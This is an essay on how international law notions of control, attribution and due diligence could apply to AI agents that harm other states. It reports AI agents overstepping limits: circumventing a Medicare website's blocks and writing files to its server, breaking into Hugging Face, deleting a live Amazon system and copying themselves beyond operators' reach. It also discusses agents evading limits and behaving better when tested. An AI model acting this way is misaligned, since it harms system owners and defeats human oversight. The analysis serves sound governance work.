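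| **No state's act** | A company's staff read and approve every message from its sales agent | A hobbyist's agent rents its own servers, and its owner can no longer get into them |

If the ministry's runaway agent counts as a tool, the state is probably responsible for what the copies do. The sales agent is under close control, yet no state is responsible for its acts unless a government is acting through the company.

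Practical control can also change while attribution stays the same. If a defence ministry had run the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, then on the tool view every step of the break-in would have been the ministry's act, even though nobody was stopping the agents at first and Hugging Face later shut them out. An engineer who read a ruling that the break-in was the state's act could not work out from it who had been able to intervene, or when.

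Other branches of international law give the word "control" other meanings, and some of these might follow practical control more closely.

### A commander's power to prevent or punish

Under command responsibility, a criminal court can convict a superior for subordinates' crimes. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) lists three conditions: the superior had effective control over the offenders, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the offenders. Effective control here means the "material ability" to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities, which is a different test from the one in the Nicaragua case.

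The leading case takes its name from Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Bosnian Serbs in 1992. Guards there killed, tortured and raped detainees. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, who had argued that nobody formally appointed him. The judges held that his actual power over the guards was decisive. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated local forces, because the prosecution had not proved that he had authority over the camp. On appeal, the prosecutors argued that substantial influence should be enough, but the judges required the material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

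Command responsibility is almost the reverse of the ICJ's approach. A commander is guilty because he had the power to control his forces and did not use it. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ treated the American power to cut off the contras' aid as only a potential for control, which was not enough to attribute the contras' acts to the United States.

Judges have disagreed about how much the law can require of a distant commander. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese rebel leader, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered, raped and looted. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, and its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority did not overturn the finding that he had effective control over his troops. But they thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a "remote commander" with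 forces in a foreign country, and had wrongly found that he failed to take reasonable measures.

An AI agent's supervisor may sit in the same building as the servers and still find out what the agent did 20 minutes too late to intervene. A court would probably treat the delay as a reason to excuse her, while an engineer would use it to measure how little control she had.

Coco doubts that command responsibility applies to AI systems. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software cannot form the guilty mind that a crime requires. In one of Coco's examples, a general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters but deploys it in a city anyway, and it destroys a school. It is unclear whether the doctrine covers this case, because the weapon is a tool and not a subordinate, even though the general's conduct looks like the kind of neglect the doctrine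 exists to punish. A superior can still be guilty if human subordinates misuse AI to commit crimes and the superior fails to act.

These objections matter to a prosecutor but much less to someone who wants to use material ability to measure control, because whether an official can stop a machine does not depend on whether the machine can commit a crime.

### Control of territory

Human rights treaties protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means its own territory. In its 1996 *Loizidou* judgment, the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey's jurisdiction extended to northern Cyprus because its army had "effective overall control" there. The judges relied on the large number of Turkish troops on active duty, and said they did not have to decide whether Turkey controlled the local authorities' policies and actions in detail. Turkey had to have real power over the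 area, but the court did not require proof that Turkey had used that power to keep Titina Loizidou from her land.

The European Court went further in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025. It held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine since 2014 and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed all 298 people on board. The judges thought whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not need to identify that person, because Russia was responsible for both its own soldiers and the armed separatists in eastern Ukraine.

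In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia lacked jurisdiction over the active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia, because nobody controls an area in the chaos of battle. In 2025 it held that Russia did have jurisdiction over people affected by its attacks across Ukraine, including in places it did not control, because it had planned and carried out the attacks to take territory. The 2025 rule may well be the right one for protecting people, but it makes jurisdiction a less reliable sign of who could have stopped what happened.

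For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of an area is the set of computers on which it runs. A government that runs a data centre can search the machines, disconnect them from the internet and cut the power. If an agent runs only there, control of the data centre is good evidence that the government could stop it. But officials may not know which of thousands of programs is attacking someone, just as an army that holds a province may be unable to catch one saboteur in it. An agent's effects may also be elsewhere. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's computers while they filled a German wiki with messages that volunteer moderators had to delete.

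### Soldiers on loan to the United Nations

When a government lends soldiers to the United Nations, it usually keeps some power over them, such as the power to discipline them or call them home. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations covers such cases. Under it, the soldiers' conduct is the organisation's act if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". Judges therefore consider who controlled each piece of conduct separately.

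Dutch courts applied this rule to the Dutch battalion that served under the UN at Srebrenica. On 13 July 1995 the battalion made Muhamed Nuhanović leave its compound, and his father Ibro went with him. Bosnian Serb forces killed them both. Muhamed's brother Hasan, who had worked as an interpreter for the UN, sued the Netherlands.

In 2011 the appeal court in The Hague held that it should consider whether the UN or the Netherlands had given a specific instruction and, if neither had, whether either had the power to prevent what the battalion did. The Dutch government was closely involved in the evacuation of the compound, and the court had no doubt that the soldiers would have obeyed an order from The Hague to let the men stay. It attributed their conduct to the Netherlands. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2013 and said that a state could have effective control without overriding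 the UN's chain of command.

This is probably the best authority for the argument that an off switch gives a state effective control, because the appeal court relied on an order that nobody had given. However, it is a national judgment about a government that was already helping to run the evacuation. A ministry that could switch off its agent but does not know what the agent is doing is in a rather different position.

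The International Law Commission also distinguished operational control from ultimate control. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the UN because the Security Council kept ultimate authority over their mission. The Commission replied in its commentary that operational control seemed more significant, since an organisation with only ultimate control hardly plays a part in the act. The distinction would be useful where several organisations have some power over an AI agent. For example, a company that can withdraw the underlying model has ultimate control, while the ministry that sets the agent's daily tasks has something closer to operational control.

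But Article 7 is a rule for choosing between two possible controllers. If neither the UN nor the government could have stopped a group of soldiers, a court would normally attribute their conduct to the government that sent them, and would not have to mention in its ruling that they were out of control.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has done most of the drafting and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human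 being operating the system". The diplomats' disagreements about control would also arise for the fisheries ministry's agent, although it is not such a system.

For some time the draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that most states endorsed it in 2025. The phrase combined judgement and control, both of which states thought necessary, and let the amount of control vary with the circumstances. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law of war already requires such judgement and control, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance. After the 2025 sessions, the group's chair moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to these weapons, according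 to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks.

In the last week of drafting, the phrase became "control and human judgment". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates took the change seriously. Israel said that the old wording invited people to read it as requiring continuous human control of a running weapon. The United Kingdom said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that it is essential that humans keep the judgement. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human, and Bangladesh worried that human involvement would become merely remote or procedural.

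The delegates also disagreed about how long human control must last. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive in seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

The Red Cross offered a way around this problem. It told the delegates that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. People can control the effects beforehand by limiting the types of target, the area and the length of the operation. The Red Cross added that several measures in the draft required only that a user "can" do something, not that the user does it.

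States then cut much of what an engineer would have wanted in the text. In an August working paper on the draft, the Red Cross (ICRC (2026)) had welcomed requirements that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which it linked to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text mentions none of these properties, and says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. However, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand how such weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

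Governments interpret even the agreed phrase, "control and human judgment", differently. Hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey said the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how.

By September, 76 states wanted to start negotiating a new agreement, but the convention's members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to open a path towards an agreement, in the words of *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), but not to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The phrase is therefore not binding for now, and a government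 that wants to know whether its weapons satisfy it has to decide for itself what the phrase means.

### The meanings compared

The table sets these meanings beside effective control under Article 8.

| Legal meaning | What must someone control? | Must they use the power, or only hold it? | Evidence with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control (Article 8) | The operation in which the wrong happened | Use it | Decisions that officials made while the agent worked |
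| Command responsibility (Čelebići) | The people who committed the crimes | Only hold it; the superior's fault lies in not using it | Who could stop the agent, how quickly, and what alerts they had |
| Control of territory (*Loizidou*) | An area | Only hold it, though it must be real | Command of the data centres and networks on which the agent ran |
| Peacekeeping (*Nuhanović*) | The particular conduct | Article 7 says "exercises", but the Dutch appeal court accepted a power to prevent | Which organisation's orders the agent would have followed, and who was already involved |
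| Weapons talks | The weapon's effects in an attack | Use judgement beforehand; for some measures, only hold the power | Limits on targets, area and time, and tests showing that they work |

### Is the ability to prevent the best measure?

The material ability to prevent is closer to practical control than the other meanings. It depends on facts instead of formal status, as Mucić's case showed, and it concerns particular offenders instead of a whole province. It also covers power that nobody used. The *Nuhanović* appeal court reached much the same idea while answering a different legal question.

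Its main advantage over Article 8 is that it accounts for neglect. Suppose an official watches the fisheries agent break into the neighbour's database and could stop it in two seconds, but does nothing. A court might hesitate to say that she controlled the operation, but she certainly could have prevented it. Humans still had control of the agent, and the official failed to use it.

The test needs several changes before it can be applied to software, though. First, it would have to drop punishment. A commander who could not have prevented a massacre may still have effective control if he can punish the killers afterwards, because soldiers who expect punishment are more likely to behave. Deleting an agent after a break-in does not deter other agents. Retraining a model might change its behaviour, but that is closer to repair than to punishment, and it comes too late to prevent the break-in.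 If the test were "prevent or punish", an operator could count as being in control of an agent it had no chance of stopping.

Command responsibility treats knowledge as a separate condition, so a commander can have effective control over troops without knowing what they are doing. This makes sense for deciding guilt, since the court considers knowledge next, but less sense for measuring control. An official with a perfect off switch cannot prevent anything if she has no idea that something is wrong. Coco points out that AI systems may develop new patterns of behaviour, so it is unclear how much a superior should have anticipated, and that they may act beyond real-time human oversight. A measure of practical control would have to treat information and time as part of the ability to control.

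It is also hard to decide when to measure the ability. Anyone who launches an agent could have prevented everything it did by not launching it. If that counted, every operator would always have been in control, including the ministry whose agent is now copying itself around the world. The Geneva idea of control over effects has a similar weakness, because people can set limits beforehand and then have no influence if the limits fail. It is reasonable to give operators credit for limits that work, such as a short list of approved websites. But once an agent has got round its limits, the test should be whether the operator can stop it from then on.

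Finally, a criminal court asks what one defendant could have done. If the defendant could have done nothing, the court acquits without examining what everyone else could have done. A claim that humans have lost control covers everyone, so to establish it for the fisheries agent, an investigator would have to show that the ministry, the company hosting the agent and the model's vendor could not have stopped it, and perhaps also that the database's owner could not have disconnected the database. In July 2026 OpenAI lost track of its agents, but humans still had the power to stop them, since Hugging Face could shut them out of its systems before OpenAI knew they were there.

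### Definitions of loss of control

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, collects definitions of loss of control. One comes from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

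The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as an AI system diverging so far from its authorised limits that its operator is "no longer able to prevent or constrain undesired and unintended outcomes", or to return it to a safe state. This is nearly the inverse of the Čelebići test for a superior's effective control over subordinates, but it leaves out the ability to punish.

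The International AI Safety Report's definition differs from the courts' tests in two ways. First, it requires that the AI be outside "anyone's" control, which is much harder to show than that one state or one commander lacked control. Second, it requires "no clear path to regaining control", which concerns the future. A court ruling on MH17 in 2025 was judging events from 11 years earlier and did not need to know whether the missile might fire again. When an agent is still running, whether people can regain control may matter more than whether they had it at the time of the first break-in.

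By this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face was probably not a loss of control, because Hugging Face removed the agents and OpenAI could still shut them down. If a state had run the test, a court would probably also have found no effective control under Article 8, but that similar-sounding finding would have almost nothing to do with whether humans had lost control.

### What a graded test would need

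A court has to give a yes-or-no answer because somebody has to win. Loss of control comes in degrees. An expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and by some definitions it includes both a chatbot that gets round a safety rule and a superintelligent system that resists shutdown. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, divides the spectrum into three bands:

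- **Deviation** is harm that falls short of national-level consequences.
- **Bounded loss of control** is severe damage that people would find difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is damage of the greatest severity that is also permanent.

The Institute for Security and Technology uses warning levels from 0 to 5. On Apollo's scale, the Hugging Face incident and a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business would both be deviations. In the Amazon incident, which Bollinger and colleagues describe, the company gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

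These bands mostly measure damage rather than control. An agent that no one can control might do nothing worse than send advertisements, while one that destroys a power grid in ten seconds might still stop when its operator asks. A useful scale would have to grade damage and control separately.

Time is probably the easiest part of control to grade. People can interrupt an agent only if they notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before it finishes. In the fisheries example, the break-in lasted 90 seconds and the official might need 25 minutes to read about it and stop it, so once it had begun she could not have prevented any of it. If it had lasted six hours, she could have prevented about 93% of it. The percentage is crude, since the agent might delete the most important file in the first minute, but it shows differences of degree between cases that a court would have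 to sort into two categories.

A graded test would also need to cover reach, meaning whether a stop order gets to every copy of an agent and whether the copies obey. An operator can measure this by sending a hundred stop orders to its own agents and counting how many work, whereas the judges in Čelebići had to infer Mucić's power from witnesses' memories of how guards behaved. Some of the operator's drills should be unannounced, in case an agent behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

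Lawyers and engineers might agree on further criteria more easily than the diplomats did in Geneva. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research note on human control of autonomous weapons written for a member of the German parliament, lists understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and attribution of responsibility. It treats swarms and weapons that lose their data link as special cases. All of these criteria would suit a scale of practical control except attribution of responsibility, because it can be clear who is to blame for an agent that nobody can stop.

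Courts also look for control at the time of a particular event, but humans may lose control without any such event. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They cite Kulveit and others, who argued in 2025 that humans could lose influence over society in this way even if no AI system sought power. Suppose the official at the fisheries ministry rejects one request in ten during her first month with the agent and one in a thousand a year later. The agent may have improved, or she may have stopped reading the requests. Her employer could find out by occasionally slipping in a request that she ought to reject. But no claimant would have reason to sue until something went wrong, and by then she might have been approving requests unread for months.

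The burden of proof would have to change as well. Before the ICJ, a claimant must prove that a state had control, and without that evidence the court finds that control was not established. This rule is fair to the accused state, but it would be dangerous to run an AI system that way. If an operator cannot tell whether its agents have copied themselves elsewhere, or whether a stop order would reach them, it is sensible to assume that control is already weaker than it should be and to require the operator to show otherwise before the agents continue. A missing log that could help a state in court could therefore count heavily against it on a scale of practical control.

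## Who answers when no state controlled the agent?

Companies run most of the powerful AI agents, and a company's acts are not normally acts of the state where it is based. If a company's agent harms another country, the harmful act may therefore not be attributable to any state, whichever control test a court applies. Australia was in roughly this position in September 2026.

### An OpenAI agent in a government website

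On 24 September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to research public spending on medicines. When the website repeatedly blocked it, the agent found a way around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

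Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on emails and messages tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, that the agent had run instructions on the server without a password but had created only a small test file. In September, neither the company nor the government had found evidence that the agent had reached personal information. Even so, Hashim (2026) writes in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* that this is thought to be the first time an AI agent has hacked a government system on its own.

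OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and, according to Hashim, does not seem to have mentioned the incident. On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where Services Australia's staff found the message a day and a half later.

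Albanese complained directly to Altman. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the breaches also affected Victoria's health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

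### Why the intrusion was not an American act

To hold the United States responsible for the intrusion itself, Australia would have to attribute it under one of the Articles on State Responsibility, and none of them fits. OpenAI is a private company, not a state organ, and researching foreign spending on medicines is not an exercise of American governmental authority. The published accounts do not suggest that any American official asked for the research, guided it or knew about it, which rules out instructions, direction and effective control. The overall control test would not help Australia either, because it requires Washington to have helped organise or plan the work.

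The American government's power to regulate OpenAI does not amount to control of the agent, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats unused power as only a potential for control. OpenAI's admission shows which company ran the agent but does not connect the agent to any government.

Australia has more options under its own law. Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a report by an unofficial tracker of AI incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's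 Medicare breach* (2026) says the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

Australia's failure-to-prevent offence makes a company liable for an associate's foreign bribery unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. A similar offence for AI could spare prosecutors from proving that anyone at the company controlled the agent. People and governments harmed by an agent can also sue its developer in national courts.

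None of this makes the United States responsible. To hold it responsible, Australia would have to complain about something the American government itself did or failed to do.

### Responsibility for failing to act

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states by actors it does not control. The classic case is *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines. The ICJ nevertheless concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

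The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships, but did not attribute the minelaying to it. Attributing the failure was easy because warning ships was a job for Albanian officials. Due diligence therefore makes a state responsible for its own officials' failure, without extending the control tests to a wider group of people. A claimant has to show that the officials could reasonably have done more.

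*Corfu Channel* also helps claimants prove their case. The ICJ said that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew what was happening there, but that a foreign victim may rely more freely on inference because it usually cannot get direct evidence. A country attacked by an agent running in a foreign data centre has much the same difficulty.

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats it as binding where an operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule for cyber activities. Australia has been more sympathetic, saying that a state should take reasonable steps to end wrongful cyber activity from its territory if it knows of the activity and is able to end it.

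### Serbia's duty to prevent genocide

The ICJ gave its fullest account of a duty to prevent in a 2007 judgment. It refused to attribute the Srebrenica killings to Serbia, but held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent them.

This duty requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but does not require it to succeed. The state breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to use those means and genocide then takes place. The duty arises once the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. How much the state must do depends largely on its "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit the crime. The ICJ assessed this capacity by the state's distance from the events and its political and other links with those people. It added that a state may act only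 within the limits of international law.

Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did. It had paid and supplied them, and Milošević had talked to Mladić while the killings were under way. This influence was not enough to attribute the genocide to Serbia under Article 8, but Bosnia had to prove it to show that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. In 1993 the ICJ had also ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, and Serbia could not point to anything it had done to that end in July 1995.

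Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts to prevent the genocide would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. But the judges awarded Bosnia no compensation, because they could not find that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried. They treated the judgment itself as sufficient satisfaction. Albania, by contrast, had to pay Britain almost £844,000, since a warning would very probably have kept the destroyers away from the mines.

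For an AI agent, compensation might therefore depend on what officials failed to do. If a regulator received a warning during an attack and could have ordered the company to shut the agent down, its inaction clearly contributed to the damage. But if the legislature failed to pass a good safety law two years earlier, the victim would find it much harder to show that the law would have made a difference.

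### What could a host state have done?

The power to switch off an agent, if never used, is poor evidence of effective control but excellent evidence of capacity to influence. A government can have similar power over an AI developer it hosts, since it can send inspectors, require safety tests and, if its law allows, order the company to stop a dangerous experiment. Its position is in some respects stronger than Belgrade's, because Mladić could ignore Milošević more easily than a company can ignore a court order.

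The 2007 judgment does not apply directly, because it interprets the Genocide Convention and the ICJ said that it was not laying down a rule for every duty to prevent. Australia would have to rely on the more general duty from *Corfu Channel*. But capacity to influence is a sensible measure for that duty too, and it produces different results for different states:

| The state's link to the agent | What it could do | When it should know of the risk |
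|---|---|---|
| It licenses the developer | Set conditions, or suspend the licence | When tests or incident reports reveal the risk |
| It hosts the developer without licensing it | Legislate, investigate, seek a court order | When incidents become public or another state warns it |
| It hosts only the data centre | Have the machines disconnected, but not change how the developer trains the agent | When somebody identifies the machines |
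| A hobbyist runs the agent from home there | Very little until the police find the hobbyist | Often only after the harm |

A claim by Australia against the United States on the June 2026 facts would probably fail. The United States had plenty of capacity to influence OpenAI, but Australia would struggle to prove that the US government knew, or should have known, of a serious risk. Hashim reports that the research organisation Transluce found signs of OpenAI agents trying to hack websites as early as 6 March, but Transluce did not publish this until September. Hugging Face did not disclose the attack on its own systems until 16 July. The harm in Australia also seems too slight to meet the Tallinn experts' threshold, since the agent took non-sensitive statistics and left a small test file.

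A claim about a similar intrusion in 2027 would be much stronger, because the risk is now public and OpenAI has provided good evidence of what reasonable precautions look like. Smalley and Greig report that the company has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, gives agents stored copies of web pages instead, and says its current monitoring would have caught the activity in Australia. A regulator could require every developer to take these precautions. If the American government knew of the danger but required nothing, and another agent then disabled a foreign benefits system, the government would have to explain why it had done so little.

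A drawback of due diligence is that knowledge creates obligations, so a government might prefer not to look for risks. A government that licenses developers and reads their incident reports will learn of risks sooner than one that leaves them alone, and may therefore have to act sooner. The phrase "should normally have learned" limits how far a government can avoid obligations this way, but the Tallinn experts did not think states had to monitor all cyber activity on their territory. Mandatory incident reporting, which Australia is considering, would make it much harder for a government to claim ignorance.

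### Can a state violate sovereignty by accident?

Suppose an American health agency, rather than OpenAI, had run the agent. If the agent was the agency's tool, the intrusion would be an act of the United States under Article 4, and Australia could claim that the United States had violated its obligation to respect Australian sovereignty. The agency would reply that it had asked only for research on spending.

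Van Benthem's article for EJIL: Talk! is about cases in which nobody in the deploying state wanted the harm or could reliably have predicted it. The incidents so far have been between companies, or between companies and governments, but she thinks similar ones could soon arise between states. She assumes that an obligation to respect sovereignty exists and uses governments' published positions on cyber operations to work out its elements, including whether a breach requires intent.

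Any requirement of intent has to come from the obligation itself, which may work differently for each of the two kinds of violation that van Benthem takes from the Tallinn Manual. A state can infringe another's territorial integrity without meaning to, much as a pilot can stray across a border. It can also interfere with a government function by accident, for instance if its agent crashes a tax office's computers. Usurping a function sounds more deliberate, although an agent told to gather evidence might search a foreign server without authorisation and without its operators knowing.

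The best precedent for an accidental violation is probably Cosmos 954, a Soviet reconnaissance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. In January 1978 it fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. The Soviet Union had not intended this and could no longer steer the satellite. In its formal claim a year later, Canada argued that the "mere fact of the trespass" established a violation of its sovereignty. No court ruled on the argument, so it is evidence only of what one government thought the law was, but it applies fairly well to an agent that has escaped its operators.

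Australia's main problem would be not intent but the fact that states have never agreed that spying by itself violates sovereignty. An agent that reads some statistics and creates a test file does little more than spy. The kind of system it enters may matter more. Van Benthem notes that Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and suggests that such labels may affect how sovereignty-based obligations apply. An accidental intrusion into a hospital network or a major data centre could therefore be more serious than one into a statistics website.

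### Adopting an agent's conduct

A state can also make private conduct its own afterwards by adopting it under Article 11, though admitting or praising the conduct is not usually enough. It can adopt conduct through actions as well as words. In 1960 a group of Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors volunteers and neither admitted nor denied her government's involvement. The International Law Commission uses the case to show that adoption can resolve doubts about whether people were acting under a state's instructions or control. If an American agency had asked OpenAI for the non-public Medicare files, knowing how the agent got them, and had then refused to return them, Australia would have some basis for arguing that the United States had adopted the agent's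 conduct. An apology from OpenAI does not support that argument, because a company cannot adopt conduct on a government's behalf.

Article 11 does not seem to let a state adopt the conduct of its companies' agents in advance, because it refers to "the conduct in question", and a minister cannot acknowledge a break-in that has not happened. An advance statement could instead be an instruction under Article 8 if it authorised particular acts. If it promised to treat a whole class of agents as acting for the state, it could bind the state as a separate undertaking. In 1974 the ICJ held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had intended to commit itself.

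A government could therefore declare that it accepts international responsibility for everything done by the agents it licenses. The wording would matter, because a promise to compensate foreign victims is only a guarantee and would leave the act attributed to the company, not the state. Few governments are likely to volunteer for more than a guarantee unless other states offer them something in return, as they could in a treaty.

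### Responsibility by jurisdiction

The broadest treaty clause would attribute to each state the conduct of every agent under its jurisdiction. Australia would then have to show only that OpenAI and its agent were under American jurisdiction, not that the United States controlled the agent.

Space law provides a precedent. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even if private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those companies. This works tolerably well because there are few launches and governments know about them in advance. AI agents would be harder to supervise this way, because a single company can start tens of thousands of them for one test and individuals can start them at home.

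A clause this broad would give governments a strong reason to regulate developers, but also a reason to watch everybody who runs an agent. It would make the state responsible for people acting on their own account, which the law of attribution is designed to avoid. More than one state can also have jurisdiction. If a Brazilian hobbyist runs a Chinese model on rented servers in Ireland, the treaty would have to specify which of the three states is responsible, or require them to share the compensation. Even if attribution were settled, the victim would still have to prove a breach, which Australia would struggle to do over a test file.

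Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a much narrower clause covering cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions within limits set by a state. A state that authorises such a weapon would be responsible for harm it causes within that authorisation, even if no human chose the individual target. Authorisation thus replaces control as the basis for responsibility, although control is still part of a defence. To escape responsibility, the state would have to prove both that its human control exceeded a threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits.

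They measure human control as a weighted average of five marks between 0 and 1. Understanding the system and being able to predict it each have a weight of 0.25. The ability to stop it has 0.30, and time to intervene and the ability to audit it have 0.10 each. The threshold depends on *p*, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and *R*, the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm:

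threshold = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*)

With *R* set at 15, the threshold is 0.875 when *p* is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues' hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, so it would meet the first threshold but not the second. They score Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China, at 0.66.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are illustrative. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A weapon that scores 0.60 on the ability to stop it and full marks on everything else gets 0.88 overall, which is above the 0.875 threshold. They therefore say that each mark needs checking separately, but the proposed clause mentions only the total.

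A bigger problem with the wording is that the clause applies to harm within the authorised limits, while the defence applies only to harm outside the programmed ones. Unless those limits differ, the defence can never succeed, and a weapon that exceeds its limits falls outside the clause. Under Articles 4 and 7, a state is already responsible for its organs when they exceed their authority. If a court treated the clause as a special rule that displaced these general ones, states could be responsible for less than they are now.

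The clause would not help Australia either, because no state authorised OpenAI's agent. *Treaty-Following AI*, which likewise concentrates on agents that states deploy, mentions that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on agents meeting certain standards, which is another option for countries in Australia's position. This would not require attributing the agent's conduct to a state, but it depends on the developer wanting access to the market.

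### Strict liability, as for satellites

Another approach would make a state pay for the damage its companies' agents do abroad, even if the state did nothing wrong. The model is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state that launches an object into space absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. The claimant does not have to prove fault or control. A "launching state" includes one that pays for a launch or provides the territory for it, so several states may be liable for the same object.

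Canada invoked the convention after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive fragments over its territory. With American help, Canada searched a vast area of snow and frozen lakes for the fragments. It put its costs at nearly C$14 million and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union, which agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

The settlement was less than a quarter of what Canada said it had spent, but more than Bosnia received. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. However, the convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and Canada's bill was mostly for finding and removing debris. Canada argued that the debris had made land unfit for use, but the settlement did not resolve that argument.

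A similar treaty for AI would base liability on the decision to launch the agent and proof of damage, instead of on control. Australia would have the same trouble as Canada, because its main losses were probably the costs of investigating the intrusion and checking its other systems. A useful treaty would have to cover such costs expressly, perhaps only above a minimum amount to spare governments from trivial claims. The victim would also have to trace the agent to its operator, which is usually harder than identifying debris from a Soviet reactor.

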